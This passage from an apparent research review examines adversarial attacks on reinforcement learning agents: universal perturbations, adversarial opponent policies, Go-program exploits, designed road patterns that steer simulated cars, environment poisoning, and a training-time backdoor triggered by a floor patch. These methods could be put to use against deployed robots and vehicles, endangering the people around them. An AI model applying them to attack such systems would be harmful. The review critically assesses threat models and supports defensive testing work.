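| PA-AD | 17.4 | 19.0 | 19.8 |
| Illusory | 16.5 | 23.8 | 19.8 |
| DAPGD | 18.8 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| CIVA | 26.1 | 85.7 | 29.7 |

In the walking task and in Crafter, the fixed pattern did more harm than any of the four established per-frame attacks. In Pong it beat only DAPGD. These results are averages over only five episodes, and Wang and colleagues don't report how much results varied between episodes. In Crafter, the ranking depends entirely on whether the agent unlocked one, two or three fewer achievements than usual.

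Some of the per-frame attacks may also be weaker here than they should be. Sun and colleagues split PA-AD into two parts because directly training a network to output pixel changes becomes intractable with images. One part learns which way to push the policy's decisions, and the other computes the pixel changes that do so. Wang and colleagues, however, describe PA-AD as training a network to output the pixel changes directly. This could explain why PA-AD, which is optimal in theory, lost to a fixed pattern in two tasks.

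Wang and colleagues attribute the weakness of per-frame attacks to the agent's memory. Perturbations that change sharply from frame to frame partly cancel out in the agent's internal summary, as the alternating bias did on the line, whereas a steady perturbation keeps pushing in the same direction. To exploit this, their own attack first records 600 per-frame perturbations and extracts the 32 patterns that best account for them. During the episode, it adjusts only the mixture of these patterns, and it blends each new mixture with the previous one so that the perturbation changes slowly.

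Another experiment in the walking task removed parts of CIVA one at a time. Letting the attack choose every pixel freely in each frame, without the 32 patterns or the blending, cut the damage from 26.1% to 12.6%, only about half of what the universal pattern achieved. With 32 random patterns, the damage was 6.9%. Keeping CIVA's own patterns but dropping the blending raised the damage slightly, from 26.1% to 26.8%. So the choice of patterns accounts for nearly all of CIVA's strength, and making the perturbation change slowly reduces the damage by less than one percentage point.

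The Pong results are still hard to explain. A universal pattern at a budget of 0.01 made Tekgul and Marchal's DQN agent lose almost every point, while one with almost ten times the budget left DreamerV3 with a score of 18 out of 21. DreamerV3's memory may be the reason, but the studies differ in other ways too. Wang and colleagues left the first 200 steps clean, and they fitted their pattern with ordinary gradient steps rather than UAP-S's search. MAD and CIVA did far more damage to DreamerV3 within the same budget, so the agent was certainly vulnerable in Pong. Either no single pattern can exploit that weakness, as at the two junctions, or Wang and colleagues' method didn't find one that could.

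## Which attackers could realistically do this?

Anyone who can leave an object where a robot will pass can carry out the last step of a scene-fixed attack. Designing the object is harder, because most published methods need a copy of the robot's policy. Attacks on the camera feed often need that copy too and, unlike scene-fixed attacks, also need access to the feed while the robot is working.

### What each attack requires

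A *threat model* describes what an attacker can change, when they can change it, what they know and what they want. An attack that requires little of the attacker in one of these respects often requires a lot in another.

The most invasive attackers write to the agent's memory, as FGSM does when it alters frames the agent has already stored. Tekgul and Marchal rule this out as unrealistic because an attacker who could rewrite the memory could ruin the agent's play by overwriting it, without needing an adversarial perturbation. *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey, also treats attacks on what the environment supplies as more realistic than attacks on the agent's internal state. CopyCAT, an attack by Hussenot and colleagues, leaves the memory alone but still needs access to each new frame.

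An attacker can sometimes alter sensor readings without breaking into the machine. *Constrained Black-Box Attacks Against Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes an attacker who can alter the observations of a team of agents but cannot read them, and compares this to sending false GPS or lidar signals. This attacker knows only the number of agents, the size of their observations and the range of the values. Such an attacker can't use FGSM, which needs the current frame, but can use perturbations prepared without seeing it.

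How much the attacker needs to know varies just as widely. *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) assumes an attacker who knows the policy, all its defences and the true state of the world at every step. The attacker in *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (2026) has only recordings of the task being done safely, possibly by another controller. From these, the attacker builds a stand-in policy and a model of the safety limits, and tests perturbations on them without querying the victim. This attacker still needs sensor access, though, to read and change the observation at every control step. The attacker in Buddareddygari and colleagues' work, by contrast, never touches the car but knows its policy completely.

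Most attackers in this literature want only to lower the agent's return. Buddareddygari and colleagues object that such an attack matters only if the agent's mistakes happen to end in disaster. Their own attack is *targeted*, meaning the attacker picks the end state in advance.

This section later covers two other kinds of attacker. In *Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2019), the attacker controls another agent in the victim's environment. In *Spiking Pitch Black* (Xu, Qu and Rabinovich, 2022), the attacker changes the environment while the victim is still learning.

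| Attack | What the attacker changes | When | What the attacker needs | Aim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | Policy input | Every frame | The policy, or its training environment | Lower return |
| *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks* | Observation | Every step | Recordings of safe behaviour | Unsafe behaviour |
| Tekgul and Marchal | Camera feed | Every frame, with a pattern made beforehand | The policy and one recorded episode | Lower return |
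| Hussenot and colleagues | Camera feed | Every frame, with masks made beforehand | The policy and recorded frames | Agent follows another policy |
| Buddareddygari and colleagues | A pattern in the scene | Once, before the run | The policy and a model of car and road | Chosen end state |
| Wang and Liu | Positions of objects | Once, before the run | The policy and recorded runs | Lower return |
| Xiao and colleagues, dynamics attack | Friction or body mass | Before the run | Trials of the policy under altered physics | Chosen end state |
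| Gleave and colleagues | An opponent's movements | Throughout the run | Practice games against the victim | Victim loses |
| Xu and colleagues | Physics of the training environment | Repeatedly, during training | A view of the victim's behaviour | Victim learns a chosen policy |

### One physical attack out of twelve

Xiao and colleagues sort attacks by whether the attacker alters the observations, the actions or the dynamics. An attacker might alter actions, for example, by exploiting a flaw in the Bluetooth link that carries commands to a robot's motors. They then sort attacks by whether the attacker knows the network's architecture, knows its weights, and can query it, meaning feed it inputs and see what it does.

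Their table lists twelve attacks: ten on observations, one on actions and one on dynamics. It marks three of the observation attacks as too slow to run in real time. A separate column records whether an attacker could apply the perturbation physically, and only the attack on dynamics gets a "yes".

In that attack, a second reinforcement learning agent searches for physical settings under which the victim's existing policy leads to a state the attacker has chosen. It changes the friction of the road, for example, and earns more reward the closer the victim comes to that state. The attacker doesn't need the policy's weights or architecture, but has to see how the policy behaves under many settings. Nobody could do this discreetly on a public road, so in practice the attacker would need a simulator and a copy of the policy to run in it, or a robot of the same model to experiment on. Xiao and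 colleagues expect this to get easier as companies sell products that use reinforcement learning. They consider altered dynamics a more realistic risk than the other two kinds of attack because the attacker leaves the robot's software, sensors and controllers alone.

The table marks one of its twelve methods as physical, but that doesn't rule out physical attacks on observations. Xiao and colleagues cite earlier work on physical attacks against the vision of self-driving cars. A fixed perturbation isn't necessarily physical, since three of the ten observation attacks reuse a single pattern and the table marks none of them as physical. The single "yes" is a judgement about feasibility, because Xiao and colleagues tested all their attacks in simulators.

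### Easier ways to break a robot

In a podcast interview with Daniel Filan, the AI safety researcher Adam Gleave objected to attacks on sensor data in general, on the grounds that an attacker who can add arbitrary noise to a robot's sensor has "much easier ways of breaking the robot". *Physically realistic attacks on deep reinforcement learning* (Gleave, 2020) gives the example of traffic, where other drivers affect what a car's camera records but can't add noise to chosen pixels or make a building disappear.

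The objection is strongest for an attacker who controls the feed and only wants the robot to fail, because that person could blank the image or replay old frames. Tekgul and Marchal exclude such methods because they are easy to detect, so by their reasoning a subtle perturbation is worth the effort only if somebody is watching for tampering. The objection is weaker for an attacker who sends false GPS signals from outside, because that person may have no other control over the machine.

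Gleave and colleagues proposed an alternative called an *adversarial policy*, in which another agent's ordinary movements confuse the victim. They tested it on simulated robots that compete one-on-one. Another team had trained the victims for 680 to 1,360 million steps by self-play, in which an agent practises against earlier versions of its opponent. The attacker could play against a victim without limit and see its actions, but not its weights.

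The victim's policy stayed frozen throughout. Gleave and colleagues defend this assumption by noting that developers of safety-critical systems usually validate a policy and then stop changing it. It also makes the attack simple, because a frozen victim is just one more part of the environment:

$$T_\alpha(s,a_\alpha)=T(s,a_\alpha,a_\nu),\qquad a_\nu\sim\pi_\nu(\cdot\mid s)$$

Here $a_\alpha$ is the adversary's action, $a_\nu$ is the victim's, $\pi_\nu$ is the victim's policy, and $T$ gives the next state. The adversary faces an ordinary reinforcement learning problem with dynamics $T_\alpha$. It trained for 20 million steps, less than 3% as many as the victim, and took about eight hours on four processor cores.

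In the game You Shall Not Pass, a runner has to get past a blocker to a finish line. The normal blocker won 47% of games, while the adversarial blocker won 86%. The adversarial blocker stayed contorted on the ground, and the runner fell over without being touched. In sumo wrestling between humanoids, where falling means losing, the adversary learned to kneel in the middle of the ring. It won 88%, 62% and 45% of bouts against three different victims, but ordinary opponents did better against the last two.

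Gleave and colleagues then hid the adversary from the runner by replacing the adversary's position in the runner's observations with a typical starting position. The blinded runner won 99% of games against the adversary. Against the normal blocker, it lost 78% of games, up from 47% when it could see. The adversary was therefore winning by affecting what the runner observed, not by physically blocking it. Odd behaviour alone wasn't enough to win in You Shall Not Pass or sumo, where opponents that moved at random or lay limp won less than 1% of games. In a penalty shootout, however, they won 30 to 50%.

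The attack was much less effective in sumo between four-legged robots. Gleave and colleagues suggest that the adversary controlled too little of the victim's observation, since its joint positions make up only 15 numbers there, compared with 24 for a humanoid. But Gleave told Filan that four-legged robots are also more stable, so the comparison can't separate the two explanations.

Attackers don't need to know the victim's internals, but knowing them speeds up this kind of attack. In *Red Teaming with Mind Reading* (2022), the best adversaries that could see the victim's internal values did as well after 5 million training steps as an adversary without that access did after 50 million.

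In the interview, Gleave expected the attack to be much harder against programs that look several moves ahead, but it worked even on superhuman ones. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, attacked KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program. An earlier adversary had beaten a 2022 version in 97% of games, and KataGo's developers had since added positions from that attack to its training. Tseng and colleagues trained a new adversary that won 91% of games against a version from late 2023, using 6% as much computation as KataGo's own training. It won less often when KataGo searched further ahead, but another adversary still won 56% of games against a 2024 version that searched very deeply. The researchers had *grey-box* access, meaning they could run the network on any position but not read its weights. Finding such a weakness takes a lot of computation,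 but using it may take none, since a human expert could reproduce the attacks. Similarly, one person can design a sign and another can put it up.

A moving adversary sees the state at each step and can respond to it, like a per-frame attacker, but its limbs can't pass through each other and its body can't jump across the ring. An object fixed in the scene can't respond, but it doesn't need a controller during the run. The practical difference may sometimes be small, since the sumo adversary mostly knelt in one place. Freezing a successful adversary in its most effective pose and seeing whether the victim still falls would test this directly.

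### Why not simply block the road?

Gleave's objection applies to fixed attacks too, because someone who can put up a printed board beside a road can also put a barrier across it. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) make this argument about stop signs in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*. Other researchers had designed markings that caused an image classifier to misread a sign, but knocking the sign over takes no knowledge of machine learning and always works, whatever the light or viewing angle. Gilmer and colleagues ask researchers who claim to be improving security to describe at least one realistic attacker who fits their assumptions.

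An attacker might choose a perturbation over a barrier because a barrier is obvious. Gilmer and colleagues found no convincing case in which an attacker needed a change to be undetectable, though they accept that a less noticeable one is easier to deny and may work for longer before anyone finds it. A sign only has to look as if it belongs there. Buddareddygari and colleagues let their pattern change a pixel's brightness by up to 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1, so people would see it, and it would have to pass as an advertisement or graffiti. Wang and Liu's changes would be easier to explain away, because an onion on a kitchen counter is not surprising.

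A barrier gives the attacker little control over what the car does next, because a well-designed car stops in front of it. An attacker who wants the car to leave the road at a particular bend has to influence its steering, which is the kind of control Buddareddygari and colleagues aim for. A sign could also mislead one company's cars without affecting human drivers.

An attacker can also affect many agents with one object, since every passing car with the same policy may react to it. This is an advantage over hacking, which requires access to each car, but not over a barrier, which stops every car. Repeated accidents at one spot would also draw investigators to the object.

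However, the attacker first has to design the object and place it in the scene. Buddareddygari and colleagues' attacker needs the policy's weights, a model of how the scene changes and a model of how the car moves. They argue that an attacker could build the two models, because anyone can collect data by driving a similar car along the same road. They assume access to the weights in order to show that the weakness exists, and don't argue that a real attacker could get them. An attacker without the weights could design the pattern against a stand-in policy, as Huang and colleagues did for per-frame noise, but it may work less well on the real one.

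Placement matters because the attacker can't adjust the pattern once the car is on its way. The pattern suits a particular approach to a particular spot, and Buddareddygari and colleagues found that it had less effect when part of it was out of the car's view. Testing it on the real road would reveal any errors but also expose the attacker.

Discovery ends the attack and may help the defender. Unlike software on a car, which can delete itself, a sign stays behind as evidence, and the car's developer can photograph it and train the policy to ignore it. Gilmer and colleagues note that a defender has a large advantage when the attacker has to move first. In the Go experiments, KataGo never lost to the original adversary after the extra training, but Tseng and colleagues could still find new ones. Similarly, an attacker whose sign no longer worked would have to design another.

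An attacker who only wants to stop a robot would do better to put an obstacle in its way. A fixed perturbation makes sense for an attacker who needs a specific outcome or needs to avoid suspicion, and who can obtain the policy or something close to it. This attacker could be an insider, someone who has stolen the weights, or a customer who can extract them from their own robot.

### Poisoning the training environment

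The attacks described so far leave the trained policy unchanged. In *environment poisoning*, the attacker changes the environment in which the agent trains so that it learns the wrong policy.

Xu and colleagues do this by altering settings such as gravity or the friction of a surface. In each round, the attacker watches how the victim behaves, and a neural network condenses these observations into a short list of numbers, $z_i$, that describes both the victim's policy and its environment. A second reinforcement learning agent uses this description to choose the next change. The victim then continues training in the altered environment. The attacker tries to keep a running cost low:

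$$c_i=(1-\omega)\,\Delta(z_i,z^*)+\omega\,\Delta(e_i,e_0)$$

The first term measures how far the victim still is from the target behaviour described by $z^*$. The second measures how far the current settings $e_i$ are from the natural settings $e_0$. The weight $\omega$ sets how much the attacker prioritises keeping the changes small.

Earlier attacks of this kind required knowledge of the victim's learning algorithm, its environment or both. Xu and colleagues' attacker starts with neither, and in a grid-world navigation task it performed about as well as an earlier white-box attack. But the researchers assume that the victim never notices that its environment keeps changing.

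*Provably Invincible Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2025) describes another route, in which the attacker can falsify the learner's observations during training without changing the environment itself. The learner then forms a wrong model of how the environment works and plans with it. The paper presents this as much easier than changing the environment's settings or replacing its rules.

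In Xu and colleagues' attack, the attacker revises the environment's settings from round to round, so the perturbation isn't fixed. The poisoned policy can misbehave even in a normal environment and has to be retrained, whereas removing a misleading sign solves the problem for every car that passes afterwards. The attacker also needs a different kind of access, because the settings have to be changed while the agent is learning. Xu and colleagues say that third parties can easily reach these settings. That is plausible for a robot that learns in a shared workshop, but less so for one that learns in a simulator on a company's own servers, where the attacker would have to break in to change the friction.

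### A perturbation that nobody intended

Wang and Liu point out that fixed perturbations can also arise by accident, without an attacker, because the place where a robot works differs from the place where it trained. For example, a household robot may work in a kitchen with a bowl on a counter that was always empty during training. Seen this way, an attack algorithm is a way to look for places where a robot might fail before it is sent to one.

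Most of the difficulties with motive and access disappear when developers use the attack to test their own agents. They already have the policy's weights, so a white-box search is realistic, and the test doesn't require an attacker who would choose a subtle pattern over a barrier. Gleave and colleagues likewise recommend using adversarial policies to find unexpected failures in settings where no one is hostile. Gilmer and colleagues point out that self-driving cars have to cope with missing stop signs, and with pedestrians who wear pictures of road signs on their shirts, whether or not anyone means harm.

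Such accidents are easy to miss in an average success rate because they persist. Suppose a robot completes 99% of its tasks across many kitchens. If passing disturbances cause the failures, every owner sees about one failure in a hundred tasks. But if the layout of the kitchen causes them, the robot may fail every time for one owner in a hundred and never for the others. If each kitchen independently has a 1% chance of having such a layout, a company that installs robots in 100 kitchens has a 63% chance of encountering at least one.

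But a high success rate for an attack does not show that accidents are common, because the attacker searches for the worst case. The trained blocker in You Shall Not Pass usually won, while limp and random ones almost never did. A finely tuned pattern is very unlikely to appear on a real billboard by accident. A few items left on a kitchen counter are much more likely, so Wang and Liu's kind of perturbation represents accidents better than a printed pattern does. To find out how often a robot will fail, a developer would have to test it in a sample of ordinary kitchens as well as search for the worst one.

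## How can a pattern placed in the scene steer an agent?

A pattern steers an agent by slightly changing its actions in one view after another, until the errors add up to a different route. Designing such a pattern is difficult because it also affects which views come next. To handle this in a simulated racing game, Buddareddygari and colleagues trained a model to predict how the car's actions change the view. Their pattern drew the car off its normal path towards a place they had picked.

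Evidence from real robots trained by reinforcement learning is more limited. In one test, a printed pattern caused the wrong action in at most about half of the views. In another, a patch on the floor worked most of the time, but only because the attackers had interfered with the robot's training.

### Working back from a picture

The game is CarRacing, which shows a car and its track from above. The policy takes the last four greyscale frames as input and sets the accelerator, the brake and the change in steering angle. Buddareddygari and colleagues trained it over 100,000 episodes with an actor-critic algorithm, which learns both a policy and an estimate of expected reward.

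The attacker begins with a picture of how the scene should look after the attack, for instance with the car off the road to the right. The pattern $\Delta o$ then has to solve

$$\min_{\|\Delta o\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\ \sum_{t=1}^{T}\left\|o_t-o_{\text{target}}\right\|_2^2$$

where $o_t$ is the view at step $t$, $o_{\text{target}}$ is the chosen picture, $\epsilon$ is the budget and $T$ is the length of the attack, usually 25 steps. The views in this formula leave the pattern out, because the attacker chooses the target picture before there is a pattern to draw in it. Summing over the whole window favours patterns that bring the car to the target early.

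The pattern affects $o_t$ only indirectly. It changes the policy's input, which changes the action, which changes the next view. To improve the pattern, the attacker needs to know how making a pixel slightly brighter would change that next view. The attacker can compute gradients through the policy, whose weights are known, and through the code that warps the pattern into each view. But the simulator computes only the next view, not how that view would differ if the car had steered slightly further left.

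An attacker could try patterns out without using gradients, but the 25-by-30-pixel rectangle leaves 750 numbers to choose. Buddareddygari and colleagues instead train a *dynamics model*, a neural network that predicts the next view from the current view and the action. One part compresses each view into a short code, and another part, which has a memory, predicts the next code. They collect training data by adding random noise to the policy's actions as it drives. Without the noise, the data would cover only normal driving, and the model would have no basis for predicting what happens as the car leaves the road.

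The search then repeats the same short drive 1,000 times, starting from a pattern of random noise. At each step of the drive:

1. The program pastes the warped pattern into the current view.
2. The policy receives the altered view and chooses an action.
3. The dynamics model predicts the next view from the clean current view and that action, and the program measures how far the prediction is from the target picture.
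4. The simulator carries out the action and supplies the actual next view.

At the end of the window, the program adds up the differences, computes the gradient for each of the 750 pixels and adjusts them all.

Taking each new view from the simulator stops the model's prediction errors from piling up. But gradients can't pass back through the simulator's views, so the search in the algorithm as published only partly accounts for how an early swerve changes what the car sees later. It does account for the car's position, which determines where the pattern appears next.

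### A car that leaves the road

Buddareddygari and colleagues tested three situations, in which the car would normally go straight, turn left or turn right. They compared each designed pattern with random patterns in the same rectangle. In the table, action error is the mean squared difference between the car's actions with and without the pattern, and the change in reward covers the 25 steps of the attack.

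| Normal behaviour | Action error, random | Action error, designed | Change in reward, random | Change in reward, designed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight on | 0.064 | 0.126 | 0% | −17.7% |
| Left turn | 0.069 | 0.138 | 0% | −32.3% |
| Right turn | 0.046 | 0.062 | −10.7% | −32.2% |

On the straight road, the random patterns caused half as much action error as the designed pattern but did not reduce the car's reward. In the right turn, the two kinds of pattern caused similar action errors, but the designed one reduced the reward three times as much. The size of the errors evidently matters less than whether they consistently push the car in one direction. Errors from the random patterns presumably cancel out over several steps, as the alternating bias did for the agent on a line.

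Only the plotted paths and final views show whether the car went where the attacker wanted; neither measure does. The car reached roughly the chosen place in all three situations, but at the wrong angle. On the straight road, the target picture showed the car completely off the road, but the attacked car ended up only partly off it. This is good evidence that an attacker can choose the direction of a failure, but weaker evidence that an attacker can choose exactly where the car ends up.

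There is also no reported success rate across different drives, and each round of the search for a pattern restarts from the same point on the same track.

### Moving the pattern and extending the attack

Buddareddygari and colleagues tested how much the rectangle's exact position matters by moving it in the straight-road scenario without changing its pattern. The attack was as strong or stronger when the rectangle was closer to the road, but weaker when it was far enough away to be partly out of view. The policy therefore responded to more than one exact arrangement of pixels, although the test never placed the rectangle on the road itself or hid it completely.

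They also varied the budget and the length of the attack on the same road. The attack loss measures how far the views were from the target picture, so a lower loss means a more successful attack.

| Budget | Loss, 15 steps | Loss, 25 steps | Loss, 30 steps | Action error, 15 steps | Action error, 25 steps | Action error, 30 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.091 | 0.090 | 0.088 | 0.064 | 0.064 | 0.063 |
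| 0.3 | 0.088 | 0.087 | 0.085 | 0.078 | 0.069 | 0.066 |
| 0.5 | 0.086 | 0.077 | 0.083 | 0.113 | 0.107 | 0.070 |
| 0.9 | 0.081 | 0.076 | 0.078 | 0.125 | 0.126 | 0.093 |

The pattern replaces the ground inside the rectangle, so the budget limits the brightness of the pattern itself. In the Atari experiments, the budget instead limited a faint pattern that the attacker added to the existing image. Here, a budget of 0.9 allows nearly everything from black to white, while a budget of 0.1 allows only a rectangle that is almost black. The attack works well only when the budget allows most of the brightness range. With a budget of 0.1 and 25 steps, the designed pattern had an action error of 0.064, the same as the random patterns, which could use the full range.

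A longer attack gives the car more time to reach the target, and lengthening it from 15 to 25 steps helped. Going from 25 to 30 steps raised the loss at the two larger budgets, the only ones at which the pattern had much effect. Buddareddygari and colleagues found that the rectangle leaves the view during those last five steps. The loss still includes those steps, but the pattern can no longer influence the policy, which can steer the car back.

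The action error falls in the longer window partly because the average now includes steps without the pattern, but this doesn't explain the whole drop. If the car had behaved exactly as before for 25 steps and then made no errors for five, the action error at the largest budget would have fallen from 0.126 to 0.105. It fell to 0.093, so the pattern designed for the longer window must also have changed the car's actions less while it was visible. An attacker therefore has to choose a target that the car can reach while the pattern is still in view.

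The experiment leaves out much of what would make a real sign difficult to design. It shows the scene from above, so the flat rectangle only shifts and turns in the image as the car moves, whereas a roadside sign would also change in apparent size and slant. There was no other traffic, and nobody printed the pattern or photographed it in changing light. The attacker also knew the whole policy. The pattern was compared only with random ones, so the results don't show how much better the dynamics model is than a simpler design method.

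### Painted lines and advertising signs

Two earlier attacks, one with patterns painted on the road and one with advertising signs, targeted networks trained to imitate human drivers, although Buddareddygari and colleagues describe them as attacks on deep reinforcement learning. An attack on painted roads from the year before the first of these did include a driver trained by reinforcement learning among its targets.

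In *Attacking Vision-based Perception in End-to-End Autonomous Driving Models* (2019), Boloor, Garimella and colleagues painted black lines on roads in CARLA, a driving simulator that came with two trained drivers. One had learned by imitation and the other by A3C, a reinforcement learning algorithm. Some lines made both drivers leave their lane or crash, and the attacks succeeded more often against the A3C driver. But the A3C driver was also worse at driving in unfamiliar places, so the comparison doesn't show that reinforcement learning itself makes a driver easier to fool. Boloor and colleagues ran most of their other experiments on the imitation driver.

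The attack had no access to gradients, so each pattern had to be tested by running the simulator. Searching over one line's position and angle took about 375 runs, but searching over two independent lines would have taken 12,960 runs, or about 45 days. The attack therefore used Bayesian optimisation, which uses the results so far to predict which pattern to try next. On a right turn, 95.2% of 600 runs with this method ended in a collision, compared with only 7.5% on a straight road. On a left turn none did, but the car almost always ended up in the wrong lane.

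These figures depend on what the search is designed to maximise. Boloor and colleagues first used the sum of the steering angles, with left and right given opposite signs. This often failed, because a car that swerves and then steers back can have the same sum as a car that never swerved. Adding up the absolute differences from normal steering worked much better, but the attacker could no longer choose the direction of the crash.

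They also tried a targeted attack, which they call hijacking, to make the car take the wrong exit at a junction without a collision or traffic violation. They recorded how the car steered when told to take the other exit, then searched for lines that would reproduce that steering. Against the imitation driver, the attack made a right-turning car go straight in 25.9% of attempts and turn left in 1.4%, but it never made a car turn left when it should have gone straight. Buddareddygari and colleagues' method requires less of the attacker, who specifies only the end state and lets the search find a route to it.

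Yang, Boloor and colleagues (2020), in *Finding Adversarial Examples for Simulated Autonomous Driving*, replaced most of the simulator runs with image editing. They recorded drives along a clean road and worked out how a flat area of the road appears in each frame. They could then paste coloured rectangles into the recordings and use gradients to adjust the rectangles' shapes and colours. This took 61 simulator runs instead of 1,000, and at most 2.5 hours instead of 7 to 25.

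A recording can't show what the car would see after a swerve, and a driver that notices a swerve usually corrects it. Yang and colleagues therefore also recorded drives with small steering errors to the left and to the right. When they designed patterns of five rectangles using only the normal drive, the average penalty for traffic violations was 4.17 points. Including the drives with errors raised it to 6.65, although the average distance from the normal path hardly changed. Using more than two extra drives didn't consistently improve the results. A few recorded drives with errors can thus partly replace the dynamics model that Buddareddygari and colleagues trained. They are enough to cause some kind of crash, but reaching a particular end state requires predicting where each action leads.

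Using gradients also increased the benefit of more complicated patterns. Going from one coloured rectangle to five raised the average penalty from 5.20 to 6.65 with the gradient-based method of Yang and colleagues, but only from 4.30 to 4.73 with Bayesian optimisation. The five-rectangle patterns were less effective in simulated weather that the search had not included, but still produced penalties between 4.37 and 5.87.

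*PhysGAN* (Kong, Guo and colleagues, 2019) used advertising signs to mislead a steering network. One network was trained to produce the signs and another to tell them from the originals, so that the finished sign looks like an ordinary advertisement. Each sign was designed using 20 consecutive frames of a drive. On one recorded straight road, the sign caused a mean squared steering error of 107, compared with 16 for a sign designed by the fast gradient sign method using only the middle frame. Changing the whole image in every frame caused an error of 116, only slightly more than the *PhysGAN* sign.

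Kong and colleagues also printed their signs, put them beside a real road and filmed them from a passing car. With an imitation McDonald's sign, the steering network's error stayed below 2.5 degrees for the first nine frames and reached 19.17 degrees in the last, when the sign appeared largest. A person was driving, so these errors didn't affect the car's path. Another test came closer to a closed loop, though the network still didn't control the car. A driver going 5 miles per hour steered by hand to follow the computed errors, and the car reached the kerb after ten seconds.

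### A printed pattern and a toy robot

In the 2022 conference version of their 2019 paper, Xiao and colleagues added a test of a printed pattern against a real robot trained by reinforcement learning. They believed this was the first adversarial attack of any kind on such a robot. The robot was an Anki Vector, a small toy with a camera, which had learned by DQN to drive around a closed playground without hitting anything. It could go forward, turn left or turn right, and it earned 3 points for each move forward and lost 10 for a collision.

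The pattern had to survive printing, the camera's colour errors and careless placement. Xiao and colleagues therefore looked for an altered image $I'$ that works under many simulated distortions at once:

$$\min_{I'}\ \sum_{i,j}\operatorname{CE}\Big(\pi\big(T_j(I\odot(1-K_i)+I'\odot K_i)\big),\,a'\Big)$$

Here $I$ is the original view, and each mask $K_i$ selects a different rectangle of the altered image to paste into it. Each $T_j$ changes the brightness or contrast of the result, or rotates it. The attacker wants the agent to take $a'$, which was the worst of the three actions for the original view. The cross-entropy CE is low when the policy $\pi$ gives $a'$ a high probability. Because the masks vary, any part of the altered image should work, so Xiao and colleagues printed the image and cut out a piece at random.

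One pattern was designed using the policy's weights and another without them. For the second, the attack estimated the gradient by changing pixels slightly and observing how the policy's output changed. Doing this for every pixel of an 84 by 84 image takes 14,112 queries, two per pixel. The attack needed fewer because pixels that matter tend to be next to each other, so it could test a random selection and then search around the ones with a large effect.

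Xiao and colleagues placed the printed pattern in five positions and the robot at 50 viewing angles, up to 60 degrees to either side. With the pattern straight ahead, the attack succeeded at 55% of the angles when they had used the weights and at 50% when they had not. With the pattern further to the left, right, top or bottom, success fell to 33–48% with the weights and 29–38% without. The pattern's position evidently mattered more than knowledge of the weights.

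These numbers are hard to interpret because Xiao and colleagues report no comparison with a blank or random sheet of paper. The robot has only three actions, so a sheet that made it choose at random would produce the wanted action about a third of the time. The results for the pattern straight ahead are clearly better than that, but several of the others are not. The test also counts success by viewing angle rather than by complete drives. It shows that a printed pattern can change the robot's decisions, but not that it can lead the robot along a route.

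### Recent tests on navigation and driving

The survey *Safety of Embodied Navigation* (2025) describes research on attacks against navigating agents as relatively limited. Much of this research targets the part of the agent that recognises objects. In *Towards Physically Realizable Adversarial Attacks in Embodied Vision Navigation* (2024), Chen, Tu and colleagues stuck partly transparent patches on household objects in a simulator and sent an agent to find those objects. They designed the patches to fool the agent's separate object-detection network, not a policy trained by reinforcement learning.

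The patches reduced the average success rate from 94.9% to 72.5%. The detector failed to recognise a patched television from 98% of the tested viewpoints, compared with 19% without a patch, but the agent still found it in 60% of attempts. An agent that walks around an object gets many chances to recognise it, and one may be enough. An attacker therefore has to fool the detector from nearly every angle to hide an object, but may need the agent to make only a few bad decisions in a row to cause a crash.

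The most successful test on a real robot required a different kind of access, to the policy's training. In *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability*, Huang, Ye and colleagues (2026) used a *backdoor*, a hidden response that the attacker builds into a policy during training and later triggers, in this case with a printed patch on the floor. The robot, a TurtleBot3, steered around obstacles using a camera and a laser scanner, and the attacker could alter only the camera's input. During training, the researchers inserted images of the patch at the 5% of steps that most influenced learning, and trained the policy to turn left, turn right, drive straight on or stop when a patch was in view.

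The patch produced the chosen behaviour in 83.5% of real-world trials with a policy trained by PPO and 76.3% with one trained by TRPO, a related algorithm. Without the patch, the PPO robot reached its goal in 89.1% of trials, compared with 91.1% for a robot with no backdoor, so ordinary testing would be unlikely to reveal the attack. The patch stays in place during a run, but the attackers trained the policy to respond to a family of similar patches. When they used a single patch design throughout training, the attack's success rate with PPO fell to 43.4%.

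Huang, Ye and colleagues describe their attacker as someone who can alter a small part of the training data, but their algorithm also gives the policy an extra training objective, which requires control over the training process. Their backdoor attack creates a weakness in the policy, whereas Buddareddygari and colleagues had to find one that was already there. The 83.5% therefore shows that a robot can reliably recognise a printed patch, but it is little evidence of how easily a patch could steer a robot whose training nobody had tampered with.

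*Beyond Crash* (2026) describes a driving attack in which the pattern does not stay fixed. The attack prepares a bank of patches and adjusts its choice among them during the drive, much as CopyCAT does with its masks. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) uses a single patch to push vision-language-action policies, which are large models that follow written instructions, towards an action the attacker chooses.

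A pattern that changes a network's output may still fail to steer the car. In *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning*, Wong, Li and colleagues (2025) put fixed patches on roads in the CARLA simulator and tested them on three complete driving systems from a public competition. They do not present these systems as trained by reinforcement learning. Patches designed to stop the car worked on all three. They report steering results for two systems, TCP and NEAT. In both, patches designed to steer the car changed the path that the network planned, but the car stayed in its lane.

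TCP and NEAT both compare the network's planned path with the satellite navigation route and override the network when the two differ too much. A conventional controller then converts the result into steering. When Wong and colleagues switched off the override, the patch steered TCP's car out of its lane but still failed against NEAT, probably because of the controller. They also replaced the network's plan with a constant left turn, which is more than any patch could achieve, and the cars stayed in their lanes as long as the override was on. The override alone rules out steering attacks on TCP in at least 30% of locations in the simulated town. The car that Buddareddygari and colleagues attacked had no such check because its policy controlled the steering directly.

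## Can moved objects or altered physics do the same?

They can, at least in simulation. Placing three ordinary items in a simulated kitchen can cut a trained agent's score to almost nothing. Changing the mass and inertia of a simulated hopping robot by at most 10% can make it fall in a way the attacker chose beforehand. In the kitchen, however, randomly placed items cause most of the same drop in score, so it is less clear how much deliberate placement adds.

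### Three items in a kitchen

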